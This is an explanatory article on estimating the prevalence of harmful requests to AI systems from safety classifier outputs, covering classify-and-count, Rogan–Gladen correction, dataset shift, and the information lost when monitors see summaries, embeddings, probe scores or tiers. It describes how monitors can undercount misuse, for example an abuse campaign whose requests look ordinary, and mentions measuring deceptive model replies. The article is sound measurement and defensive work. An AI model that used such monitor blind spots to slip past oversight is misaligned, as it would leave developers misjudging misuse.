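# Estimating how common harmful requests are when the safety monitor sees only summaries or scores

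## How is the share of harmful requests estimated from a classifier's output?

AI developers want to know the *prevalence* of harmful requests, which is the share of requests to their systems that are harmful, such as those asking for help with fraud or a weapon. A large chatbot gets too many requests for people to read them all, so developers run a classifier, a program that marks each request as harmful or harmless or gives it a score, and estimate the prevalence from its output. Classifiers make mistakes, and when harmful requests are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests and have used corrections for it since the 1960s. These corrections use error rates or probabilities learned from older requests that people have labelled, so they require the new requests to resemble the old ones in some respects. That is harder to ensure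 when the safety monitor receives only a summary or a score instead of the full request.

The labelled requests are the *validation data*. The *live traffic* is all the requests that arrive after deployment, which are usually far more numerous and have no labels. The developer wants to estimate the prevalence of harmful requests in the live traffic. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, named this task *quantification* to distinguish it from classification, which aims to label each item correctly. A developer needs the right answer about a particular account to decide whether to suspend it, but needs only the total to tell whether misuse rose after a product launch. Errors on individual requests don't affect the total if they cancel out. Esuli, Fabris and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Quantify*, give an example in which a classifier with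 10 false alarms and 10 misses gets the count exactly right, while one with 8 false alarms and 10 misses gets it wrong, despite being the better classifier by the usual score.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains some of the best-known figures of this kind. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% of messages showed signs of possible psychosis or mania. Developers face the same statistical problem when estimating the share of requests for weapons, although people in distress are not misusing the system. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the published numbers substantially, and that the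 estimates may change as its definitions and methods develop and as users behave differently.

Even a low rate of false alarms can make the flagged share much larger than the true share. If 0.05% of messages belong to a category, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all the others, it flags about 0.145% of messages, nearly three times the true share. Halving the false alarm rate would lower the flagged share to 0.095% with no change in what users write. OpenAI's post includes neither its system's error rates nor the formula behind the percentages, so a reader cannot redo the calculation.

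### A validation set of 100,000 requests

An invented validation set of 100,000 requests can illustrate the standard formulas. Of these, 1,000 are explicit, meaning they ask outright for something dangerous. Another 9,000 are ambiguous, such as a question about which household chemicals react badly together. The other 90,000 are ordinary.

Even the explicit requests are not all harmful, because a novelist and a poisoner can type the same sentence. Since the text may not show the writer's intent, a reader can have at most a *posterior*, the probability that a request is harmful given what the reader observes of it. Suppose that later investigation settled the intent behind every request, so that the labels are correct.

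| Kind of request | Requests | Posterior | Harmful | Harmless | Monitor's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1,000 | 0.80 | 800 | 200 | flagged |
| Ambiguous | 9,000 | 0.10 | 900 | 8,100 | flagged |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 1 in 300 | 300 | 89,700 | not flagged |
| All | 100,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 98,000 | |

There are 2,000 harmful requests, so the true prevalence is 2%. The monitor receives only a summary, which merges two of the three kinds of request, explicit and ambiguous, into the single value "flagged".

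The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 1,700 of 2,000, or 0.85. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 8,300 of 98,000, or 0.0847. (Epidemiologists call the true-positive rate sensitivity and one minus the false-positive rate specificity.) A posterior is the probability that a request is harmful given whether the monitor flagged it. Of the 10,000 flagged requests, 1,700 are harmful, so the posterior given a flag is 0.17. Given no flag, it is 300 in 90,000, or 1 in 300. The true-positive rate is easy to confuse with the posterior given a flag, and the mistake is serious because this monitor catches 85% of harmful requests, yet 83% of the requests it flags are harmless.

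### Counting the flags

The obvious estimate is the flagged share itself. Forman called this *classify and count*, here CC:

CC estimate = flagged requests / all requests

On the validation set CC gives 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%, five times the truth. The law of total probability explains where the excess comes from:

flagged share = true-positive rate × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

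With the numbers above, harmful requests contribute 1.7 percentage points to the flagged share and harmless ones contribute 8.3. CC is also unreliable for tracking trends. If the two error rates stay the same, CC gives 8.5% when no requests are harmful, 10% when 2% are, and 11.5% when 4% are, so a doubling of misuse from 2% to 4% would look like a rise of about 15%. CC would be right only if 36% of requests were harmful, because only then would this monitor's false alarms and misses balance.

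More training data does not fix the problem. Forman trained classifiers on 21 text-classification tasks and tested them on sets in which 20% of the items were positive. As the number of positive training examples grew, the corrected count described below converged on 20%, while CC did not. Other researchers have tried to improve CC by training the classifier to flag as many items in the training data as are actually positive. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, analysed one such proposal and found that it can work in principle if prevalence is the same or nearly the same in the new data as in the training data. A developer who knew that the prevalence had barely changed would have little need for the estimate, because the training data would already show the approximate prevalence.

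### Correcting the count with error rates

The equation for the flagged share has one unknown in it, the prevalence, provided that the developer takes the two error rates from the validation data. Solving for it gives *adjusted classify-and-count*, or ACC:

ACC estimate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that would appear even if every request were harmless. The division then scales up the remainder to account for the harmful requests that the monitor misses. On the validation set, ACC gives (0.10 − 0.0847) / (0.85 − 0.0847) = 0.02, which matches the true share of 2%.

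The formula comes from the study of screening tests, where a cheap, imperfect test is used in place of a proper diagnosis. Esuli and colleagues trace it at least as far back as Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966), which used it to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a test with known error rates. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Forman described it for text classifiers as "adjusted count".

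An example from medicine shows that the correction can change an estimate substantially and still leave it very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its specificity at 0.969. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

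The variance formula that Rogan and Gladen derived makes the reason visible. Write π for the prevalence and q for the flagged share, and let there be n live requests, with m harmful and r harmless requests in the validation data. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

[ q(1 − q)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/r ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When harmful requests are rare, π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is close to one, so errors in the true-positive rate hardly matter and errors in the false-positive rate matter a great deal. The running example behaves the same way. If the true-positive rate were 0.75 instead of 0.85, with the same 10% of requests flagged, ACC would return 2.3%. If the false-positive rate were one percentage point lower than 0.0847, it would return 3.3%, and if it were one point higher, 0.7%.

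Large samples reduce the random error in the estimate. With 98,000 harmless requests in the validation data and a million live requests, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points. But large samples don't correct the error from a false-positive rate that is one percentage point higher on live traffic than on the validation data.

ACC can also return impossible values. If the monitor flagged only 8% of a month's traffic, less than its assumed false-positive rate, the formula would give a prevalence of −0.6%. Forman replaces such negative results with zero. Esuli and colleagues consider this a heuristic with little justification that can badly bias the results. Edwards and colleagues suggest that an impossible value may mean the error rates do not apply to the population being studied, which is a more useful interpretation. The formula gives no estimate when the true-positive and false-positive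 rates are equal, because a flag then carries no information about harm.

### Averaging the probabilities

A yes/no flag throws away the difference between a request that is almost certainly harmful and one that only might be. *Probabilistic classify-and-count*, or PCC, keeps it. The developer learns the posterior for each kind of input on the validation data, looks up that posterior for every live request, and takes the average:

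PCC estimate = sum of the posteriors of all live requests / number of live requests

With full requests as the input, the sum over the validation set is 1,000 × 0.80 + 9,000 × 0.10 + 90,000 × 1/300 = 2,000, so PCC's estimate is 2%. With the monitor's summaries as the input, the sum over the same set is 10,000 × 0.17 + 90,000 × 1/300, which is also 2,000, so the estimate is unchanged.

The idea of adding up probabilities goes back to the information-retrieval researcher David Lewis in 1995. According to Esuli and colleagues, *Quantification via Probability Estimators* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2010) was the first paper to use it as a quantification method. Between those dates, Forman had considered the idea and dismissed it as "ill-conceived". He objected that a posterior has the prevalence of the validation data built into it. In a set where 2% of requests are harmful, a flag means a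 17% chance of harm. If 4% were harmful and the monitor's error rates were unchanged, the same flag would mean a chance of about 29%, but PCC would still use 17%. This objection is sound if the error rates stay fixed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) assumes instead that the posteriors stay fixed while the mix of inputs changes, in which case the average posterior is exactly the prevalence.

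### From the validation set to new traffic

ACC and PCC both return 2% on the validation set because each formula only recombines numbers taken from that set, so the result is not evidence for either method. They have to be tested on new requests. Suppose that next month the monitor flags 15% of live traffic instead of 10%. ACC gives (0.15 − 0.0847) / (0.85 − 0.0847), or 8.5%. PCC on the summaries gives 0.15 × 0.17 + 0.85 × 1/300, or 2.8%. These estimates differ by a factor of three, so at most one of them is right.

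ACC and PCC differ because they reuse different numbers from the validation data. ACC reuses the error rates, 0.85 and 0.0847, which is correct if harmful requests as a group look the same as they did in that data and harmless ones do too. This is called prior probability shift. PCC reuses the posteriors, 0.17 and 1 in 300, which is correct if each input is still as likely to be harmful as before, which is called covariate shift.

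Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to language models that grade the answers of other models. They have human labels for a small set of answers and only the model's verdicts for a larger one. Because the answers that get human labels are chosen at random, the error rates are the same in both sets by design. A developer who labelled last spring's requests and wants to estimate this autumn's prevalence has no such guarantee. Medical screening is a poor guide here because, as Esuli and colleagues point out, a screening test typically has known and fairly constant error rates, and a classifier usually does not. What must stay the same between the validation data and the live traffic for a correction to work, and can it stay the same when the monitor sees only a summary?

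## What can change between validation data and live traffic, and which estimator does each change allow?

ACC and PCC each work only if the numbers they reuse from the validation data still hold for the live traffic. To describe what may change, statisticians write x for a request and y for its label, harmful or harmless, and look at how common each combination of the two is. They can split that frequency into factors in two ways:

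P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x given y)

Here P(x) is the mix of requests, P(y given x) is the posterior, and P(y) is the prevalence. P(x given y) describes what harmful requests, or harmless ones, look like as a group. Both equations are true of any body of traffic. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use *dataset shift* for any difference in P(x, y) between the labelled data and the data that a classifier later receives. They sort the kinds of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed. The field needed a consistent scheme because published definitions conflicted. One definition of covariate shift that they collected has the posterior changing, whereas the term usually means that the posterior stays fixed.

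### Covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y given x) does not. ("Covariate" means an input.) Suppose a developer launches a chemistry tutor, and in every 100,000 requests, the ambiguous ones rise from 9,000 to 18,000, the ordinary ones fall to 81,000 and the explicit ones stay at 1,000. If an ambiguous request still has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the other two posteriors are also unchanged, this is covariate shift. The prevalence rises from 2% to 2.87% because ambiguous requests, which are riskier than ordinary ones, have become more common.

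Under *prior probability shift*, P(y) changes but P(x given y) does not. An abuse campaign that doubled the number of harmful requests would have this effect if the new ones resembled the old. In the validation set, 40% of harmful requests are explicit, 45% are ambiguous and 15% look ordinary. Those shares would have to stay the same in live traffic, as would the corresponding shares among harmless requests.

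*Concept shift* is a change in the link between requests and labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in the posterior while the mix of requests stays the same, or a change in what the classes look like while the prevalence stays the same. A developer can cause it by rewriting the usage policy. If the new policy counts 1,800 of the 8,100 harmless ambiguous requests as harmful, the prevalence rises to 3.8% even though users send the same requests as before. The monitor still flags 10% of requests, and ACC and PCC still give 2%. The developer has to relabel the validation data under the new policy.

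Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Later researchers have defined some combined shifts that permit an estimate. Combined shifts are probably not rare for an AI developer, since a product launch and an abuse campaign can easily happen in the same month.

### From each assumption to its estimator

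PCC follows from covariate shift in two steps. The law of total probability gives the live prevalence as a sum over all kinds of request:

live prevalence = sum over x of P_live(x) × P_live(harmful given x)

The developer can observe P_live(x) but not the live posterior, because nobody has labelled the live traffic. Covariate shift allows the developer to put the validation posterior in its place:

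live prevalence = sum over x of P_live(x) × P_validation(harmful given x)

The right-hand side is the average of the validation posteriors over live traffic, which is the PCC estimate. In the month of the tutor launch, it is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 1/300, or 2.87%.

The substitution also requires every kind of live request to have occurred in the validation data. If the tutor attracts questions unlike any in that data, the estimator has no posterior to use for them. Kinds of request that are rare in the validation data cause a milder version of this problem. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Storkey warned that posteriors learned on one dataset can be badly biased for the inputs that dominate another.

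*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) gives another way to compute the same estimate. The developer counts the harmful requests in the validation data, multiplying each by its *importance weight*, which is the frequency of that kind of request in live traffic divided by its frequency in the validation data. In the tutor example, the weights are 1 for explicit requests, 2 for ambiguous ones and 0.9 for ordinary ones, so the total is 800 × 1 + 900 × 2 + 300 × 0.9, which is again 2,870 in 100,000. Tasche suggests using this to cross-check PCC. The check can reveal badly estimated posteriors or weights, but both methods assume covariate shift, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds.

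ACC instead starts from the equation that splits the flagged share into correct flags and false alarms. For live traffic, this equation has three unknowns, the prevalence and the two error rates. Under prior probability shift, harmful requests as a group look the same as they did in validation, and so do harmless requests. Whether the monitor flags a request depends only on the request, so an unchanged monitor flags the same share of each group as before. The developer can therefore use both validation rates and solve the equation for the prevalence, which gives the ACC formula.

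*Fisher Consistency for Prior Probability Shift* (Tasche, 2017) proposed a minimum standard for estimators of this kind. An estimator is *Fisher consistent* if, in Cox and Hinkley's words, it "should give exactly the right answer" when applied to the whole population. Tasche's definition requires the estimator to return the true prevalence for every distribution in a given set of possible live distributions. An estimator can therefore be Fisher consistent for one kind of shift but not another. ACC is Fisher consistent for prior probability shift if its two error rates differ, and PCC is Fisher consistent for covariate shift.

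When an estimator's assumption fails, its estimate can be very wrong however much data the developer collects. After the tutor launch, the monitor flags 19% of requests, and ACC estimates the share of harmful requests as (0.19 − 0.0847) / (0.85 − 0.0847), or 13.8%, when the true share is 2.87%. The estimate is too high because ACC treats the extra flags from 9,000 additional chemistry questions as evidence of more misuse.

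Good experimental results are not a substitute for this standard. CDE-Iterate, a method that repeatedly retrains a classifier, matched or beat ACC in earlier experiments, but Tasche constructed a case of prior probability shift in which it converges on the wrong prevalence. Fisher consistency isn't enough by itself either, because it ignores sampling error.

### A month in which misuse doubles

Suppose prevalence doubles to 4%, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as they did in the validation set. This is prior probability shift. The monitor now flags 11.53% of requests, and ACC gives (0.1153 − 0.0847) / (0.85 − 0.0847) = 4.0%, which is correct. PCC gives 2.7% from full requests and 2.3% from the flag alone.

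Forman objected to this error. By Bayes' rule, the change in prevalence multiplies every request's odds of being harmful by the same factor, here about 2.04. The probability that a request is harmful therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.89 if it is explicit, and from 0.10 to 0.18 if it is ambiguous.

Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, worked out how far PCC falls short in this situation. The paper is about forecasting next year's loan defaults from last year's, but the formula applies to any two classes:

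PCC estimate = (1 − R²) × old prevalence + R² × new prevalence

R² is the variance of the posteriors in the validation data divided by π(1 − π), where π is the old prevalence. It is 0 if every input has the same posterior and 1 if every posterior is either 0 or 1. In the example, R² is 0.35 for full requests, so the PCC estimate rises by 35% of the true two-point increase. For the flag, R² is 0.13, so the estimate rises by 13% of that increase. A developer who tracked misuse with PCC would therefore underestimate the size of every rise and fall.

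Two recent papers on language models that grade other models' answers found that ACC-type estimators had little or no bias when the share of correct answers differed between the labelled and test data. In simulations, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) held the true share at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, and an ACC-type estimator stayed unbiased throughout. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared ACC with a method that, like PCC, averages calibrated scores, using test data in which about 51% of answers were correct. ACC's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while the averaging method was 14 points too low when 30% of the labelled answers were correct and 14 points too high when 70% were. Those errors are about what Tasche's formula predicts for an R² of 0.3. Both papers created prior probability shift by design,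 changing only the balance of the classes, so their results confirm the algebra but don't show whether real traffic changes in that way.

The developer in the example doesn't know that prior probability shift has occurred. All it has is the live traffic without labels, and that traffic fits another history equally well:

| Kind of request | Validation set | Live traffic | Harmful, if both classes look the same | Harmful, if the posteriors are the same |
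|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1,000 | 1,796 | 1,600 | 1,437 |
| Ambiguous | 9,000 | 9,735 | 1,800 | 973 |
| Ordinary | 90,000 | 88,469 | 600 | 295 |
| All | 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 | 2,705 |

The two histories could produce live requests that are identical word for word. In one, the prevalence is 4.0% and ACC is right. In the other, explicit and ambiguous requests have become more common for reasons unrelated to the intent behind them, the prevalence is 2.7%, and PCC on full requests is right. For a developer that sees only the flagged share of 11.53%, the range of possible prevalences is even wider, from 2.3% if the posterior given a flag has stayed the same to 4.0% if the error rates have. Tasche's 2023 paper calls the estimation problem ill-posed because the data do not determine an answer without an assumption about what stays fixed.

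Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out prior probability shift. Tasche pointed out in 2017 that under this shift ACC should return the same prevalence whichever classifier supplies the flags, so a large disagreement between classifiers is evidence against it. If the developer had another monitor that flags only explicit requests, ACC would give 2.0% with that monitor and 13.8% with the original one after the tutor launch, so at least one estimate would be wrong. In the month of doubled misuse, both would give 4.0%. They would also both give 4.0% if the prevalence were 2.7%, because the live requests are the same in both histories, so agreement doesn't prove that prior probability shift occurred. Covariate shift for full requests is even harder to rule out, because any mix of familiar requests is compatible with unchanged posteriors. Only new labels could show that the posteriors had changed.

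### Which assumption suits harmful requests?

Developers cause some of the difference between validation data and live traffic by how they choose requests to label. Harmful requests are so rare that a random sample of traffic contains few of them, so developers have good reason to label a sample that contains more. If they choose requests by something visible in the text, such as a keyword, the posterior (the probability that a request with a given text is harmful) is the same in the sample as in the traffic, and covariate shift holds by design. If they instead combine 1,000 random harmful requests from past investigations with 1,000 random harmless ones, the distribution of texts within each class is the same as in the traffic, and prior probability shift holds by design. The error rates from this second set are usable, but the posteriors are not, because half the set is harmful.

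Careful sampling does not protect against later changes, which researchers usually handle by reasoning about causes. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, distinguish problems in which the input causes the class from problems in which the class causes the input. Storkey built this distinction into the definitions of covariate shift and prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues followed, restricting covariate shift to the first kind of problem and prior probability shift to the second.

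Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected to assuming that a classifier's error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. In one of their examples, the inputs cause the class: a golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. A spell of fine weather means more golf, but more of the days without golf are also fine days when the golfer is busy. A classifier that uses only the weather would therefore have a higher false-positive rate. Fawcett and Flach replied that the objection holds for problems of this type, but gave counterexamples in which the class causes the inputs. In an epidemic, more people are infected, but each infected person has the same fever and cough as before, unless the organism mutates. The error rates of a diagnosis based on symptoms can therefore stay the same as prevalence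 rises.

Fraud is a closer analogy to harmful requests than golf or influenza, but researchers disagree about its causal direction. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit card fraud as a typical case of the input causing the class, since the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach treat mobile phone fraud as a case of the class causing the input, since fraudsters and legitimate customers each produce their own pattern of calls. Both descriptions are reasonable because the first defines the label by what someone did and the second by who did it. "Harmful request" can likewise mean a request that breaks the written policy or a request from someone who intends harm.

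If harmful means ill-intended, the intent produces the text, which makes prior probability shift the more plausible assumption. An increase in poisoners would then bring more requests of the kind poisoners already send. But this assumes that the mix of people within each class stays the same. Webb and Ting warned that error rates may change when a class contains subclasses that grow at different speeds, and Fawcett and Flach conceded that phone fraud has this problem because there are several types of both fraudsters and customers. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify the growth of one cluster within a class as a separate kind of shift, local covariate shift.

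An abuse campaign is likely to be exactly that, since its members may share a template or a trick for avoiding the monitor. Suppose that misuse doubles from 2% to 4% in a month, as before, but that all the additional harmful requests look ordinary to the monitor and it flags none of them. The true-positive rate falls from 0.85 to 0.425, and the monitor flags 9.8% of traffic. ACC estimates misuse at 1.8%, so the developer would report a slight fall that month.

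The assumption is more likely to fail for harmless requests than for harmful ones. Harmless requests make up 98% of the traffic in the example, and they change with product launches, school holidays and news events. Even a small change in the false-positive rate can distort ACC's estimate, as section 1 showed. Prior probability shift is therefore most plausible over short periods in which the products and their users stay much the same.

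Researchers who use ACC often have to assume, without testing, that the error rates they measured still hold on new data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the error rates of a language model used as a grader can in principle be reused when it grades several different models, if a "judge-invariance assumption" holds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, measured a grader's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs compared one human reviewer with another, and the paper calls the transfer to those comparisons "a plausible but untested assumption".

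The case for covariate shift is much stronger if "harmful" means that the text breaks the policy, because the words of the request then determine the label. In a 2022 paper on covariate shift, Tasche observes that when the full input determines the class, covariate shift holds for any live traffic. Every posterior is then 0 or 1, and no change in the mix of requests can alter it. Prior probability shift may hold at the same time, as González and colleagues note for classes that do not overlap, because multiplying the odds leaves a probability of 0 or 1 unchanged. The argument still holds if the labelers sometimes disagree. The posterior for a borderline text is then the probability that a labeler would call it harmful, which stays fixed as long as the labelers and their instructions do.

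A new policy breaks this, as in the concept shift example, and so does any definition of harm that depends on facts outside the text. The posteriors in the validation set depend on the intent of the people asking. An ambiguous question has a 10% chance of being harmful only because about one in ten of the people who asked it meant harm. If the tutor's 9,000 additional chemistry questions all come from students who mean no harm, the posterior for an ambiguous request halves to 5%. The true prevalence is then 1.97%, but PCC still gives 2.87% even though it has the full text of every request. A developer could reduce this error by adding what it knows about the account or the product to the input, but it would then have to learn a posterior for many more kinds of input.

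A developer therefore has good grounds for assuming covariate shift if it defines harm by its written policy, keeps that policy fixed and processes full requests. Those grounds depend on the estimator having the text that determines the label. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024), a paper on estimating prevalence with classifiers whose inner workings are unknown, similarly notes that even when inputs cause the label, we need a further assumption to conclude that a given score still corresponds to the same probability. The same is true of a summary, because the probability of harm given the summary can change even if the probability given each full request stays fixed.

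## What does a safety monitor see instead of the full request?

Safety monitors often work from a *reduced input*, meaning anything computed from the full request that omits some of its information. They do so because running a language model over all traffic is expensive, very long records exceed what a model can read at once, and conversations contain private details. Information can be lost before the classifier runs, when a program shortens the text or passes on only part of it. It can also be lost when the classifier converts the text into numbers, or afterwards, when the developer turns a detailed score into a tier or a flag.

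Developers built most of the systems described here to find abuse or to study how people use AI. A summary good enough for those purposes may still be a poor basis for estimating how common harmful requests are.

### Before the classifier

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that judges one interaction at a time cannot tell which. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A language model condenses each interaction, which can include images and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a few hundred tokens about the user's intent, any real-world outcomes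 and details such as the language. The model could review only one full interaction at a time, but it can read hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and write a report on the overall pattern. It also assigns one of the tiers of harm defined in its instructions, and Anthropic uses that tier to decide what people should review.

This process discards the exact wording, the images and most of the detail of each interaction. But a report on a user can contain evidence that no single request does, such as the same click repeated hundreds of times.

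Summaries can also make a monitor more accurate. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as monitors of AI agents that operate computers. Average accuracy was only 77%. Hierarchical summarization improved performance by up to 13%, but they still considered the monitoring unreliable. A summary cannot contain more information about a request than the full text. But a monitor that overlooks things in a long record may do better with a short one, so better detection is not evidence that the summary kept everything relevant.

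Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study conversations without having people read them, at an estimated cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio uses summaries mainly to protect privacy. A model extracts *facets* from each conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or what the user wanted. Descriptions can be at most two sentences long and must leave out proper nouns and anything that identifies a person. In a test, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. But leaving out names can make harm harder to judge. A request for insults about a named classmate and one for insults about a character in a novel could both become "the user asked for insults about a person".

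A screening step can remove whole conversations before grading. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 and used a small model to discard those that looked irrelevant. Only 110,233, or 7.4%, went on to a larger model for grading. Privacy rules also prevented the study from following users across conversations.

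The screening step discards some of the cases that the study was trying to count. In a test on 5,000 conversations from user feedback data, it discarded 12% of those that the larger model graded as moderate or severe. If it discards the same share of these cases in ordinary traffic, the study's counts of them would be about 12% too low. That estimate may not hold, because the screening model discarded 78% of the feedback conversations but 93% of the random ones, so the two sets clearly differ. The screening step also discards conversations in which the user shows malicious intent, which the study was not about, so a developer could not reuse the remaining conversations to estimate how common harmful requests are.

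Monitors can also miss information when they see too little of a user's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request may look benign unless the reader knows about signs of harmful intent in an earlier conversation. The company therefore has a model write *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A safety summary provides context that the new message lacks, but it contains much less information than the earlier conversation.

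Some systems label only part of a conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave after release. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders, which are language models with fixed instructions, label only that reply. This measures the rate of bad replies, so harmful requests that the model refuses are not counted. The sample also excludes business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, any of which could have a different rate.

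Removing information does not always cause a measurable loss of accuracy. Williams and colleagues repeated part of their study on public conversations and hid the new model's written reasoning from the graders. The average error for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Inside the classifier

A classifier may lose some of a request's text even when it receives all of it. Clio turns each short description into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It then groups similar lists into clusters and gives each cluster a title. An analyst who sees only the title cannot tell the conversations in that cluster apart.

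Tamkin and colleagues used these clusters to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a model read 500,000 full conversations and give each a concern score from 1 to 5. A cluster's average concern score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. This is fairly strong agreement, but two methods can agree on a cluster's average while disagreeing about many of its conversations.

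In some clusters they disagreed even on average. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained roleplay with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues list both clusters as likely cases of classifiers missing harmful content. If every conversation in the two clusters was harmful, these percentages are the true-positive rates for two kinds of harmful request, and the overall rate would change with the mix of the two, as Webb and Ting warned.

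A monitor that uses an activation probe sees the input transformed but not shortened. *Activations* are the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text, and a *probe* is a small classifier that reads them. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built one for the AI company Reflection AI to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Having a second language model check every step would be slow and expensive, but the probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters and reduced the main model's output by 0.6% when it ran on an additional chip.

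The activations at any point in a conversation can reflect everything that came before. But the probe compresses them into a smaller set of numbers, and its memory of earlier text has a fixed size however long the session is. Missing details are also harder to spot than in a summary, because a person cannot find them by reading a list of activations and comparing it with the original request.

### After the classifier

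The probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises a flag if any score crosses a threshold. A yes/no flag leaves out the scores themselves, but this loss of detail is the easiest to avoid because the developer already has the scores and can store them.

The error rates of a flag can also vary greatly between kinds of traffic. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that their probe would flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in their validation data. On the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, but at the same threshold it flagged only 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of coding work. A developer who applied ACC to the coding sessions using the false-positive rate from the test data would get a negative prevalence estimate.

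Tiers preserve more information than a flag, but a conversation can still be placed in the wrong tier. Sharma and colleagues used four levels, from none to severe. Their grading model chose the same level as a person in 74% of 350 test ratings and came within one level in 96%. An error of one level may not matter for finding conversations worth studying, but it matters more for counting the severe ones. The study found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. For a category this rare, a small number of cases wrongly moved up from the level below can change the count considerably.

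A tier may also be open-ended. Sumers and colleagues told their model to flag clearly harmful uses even if its instructions did not list them, and it flagged unlisted attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. This helps to discover new kinds of abuse, but it makes a rise in the count harder to interpret, because the model may have started to include something it previously left out.

### What did the labeller read?

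The people who label the validation data may read the full requests or only the reduced inputs that the monitor receives, such as summaries. If they read the full requests, the developer learns how often a request with a given summary is harmful. If they read only the summaries, the developer learns instead how often a summary looks harmful to a labeller.

In the validation set of 100,000 requests from section 1, labellers who saw only the monitor's summaries might call all 10,000 flagged requests harmful and all the others harmless. The monitor would then appear to have a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero. CC, ACC and PCC would all return 10% instead of 2%, and no one could detect the mistake from the validation data.

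Covariate shift would even hold for the summaries, because each summary would determine its own label. The estimate would reliably measure how many requests have summaries that look harmful, but not how many requests are harmful.

The systems in this section use several sources of labels:

| What the labels are for | What the labeller read | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summarization: harm class of a user | The report on the user, then original requests if the report looked suspicious | Staff |
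| Clio: check of the safety classifiers | The full conversation | Language model |
| Disempowerment study: check of the severity levels | A single conversation | A person |
| Deployment simulation: rate of bad replies | The conversation, with a label for the last reply only | Language model |
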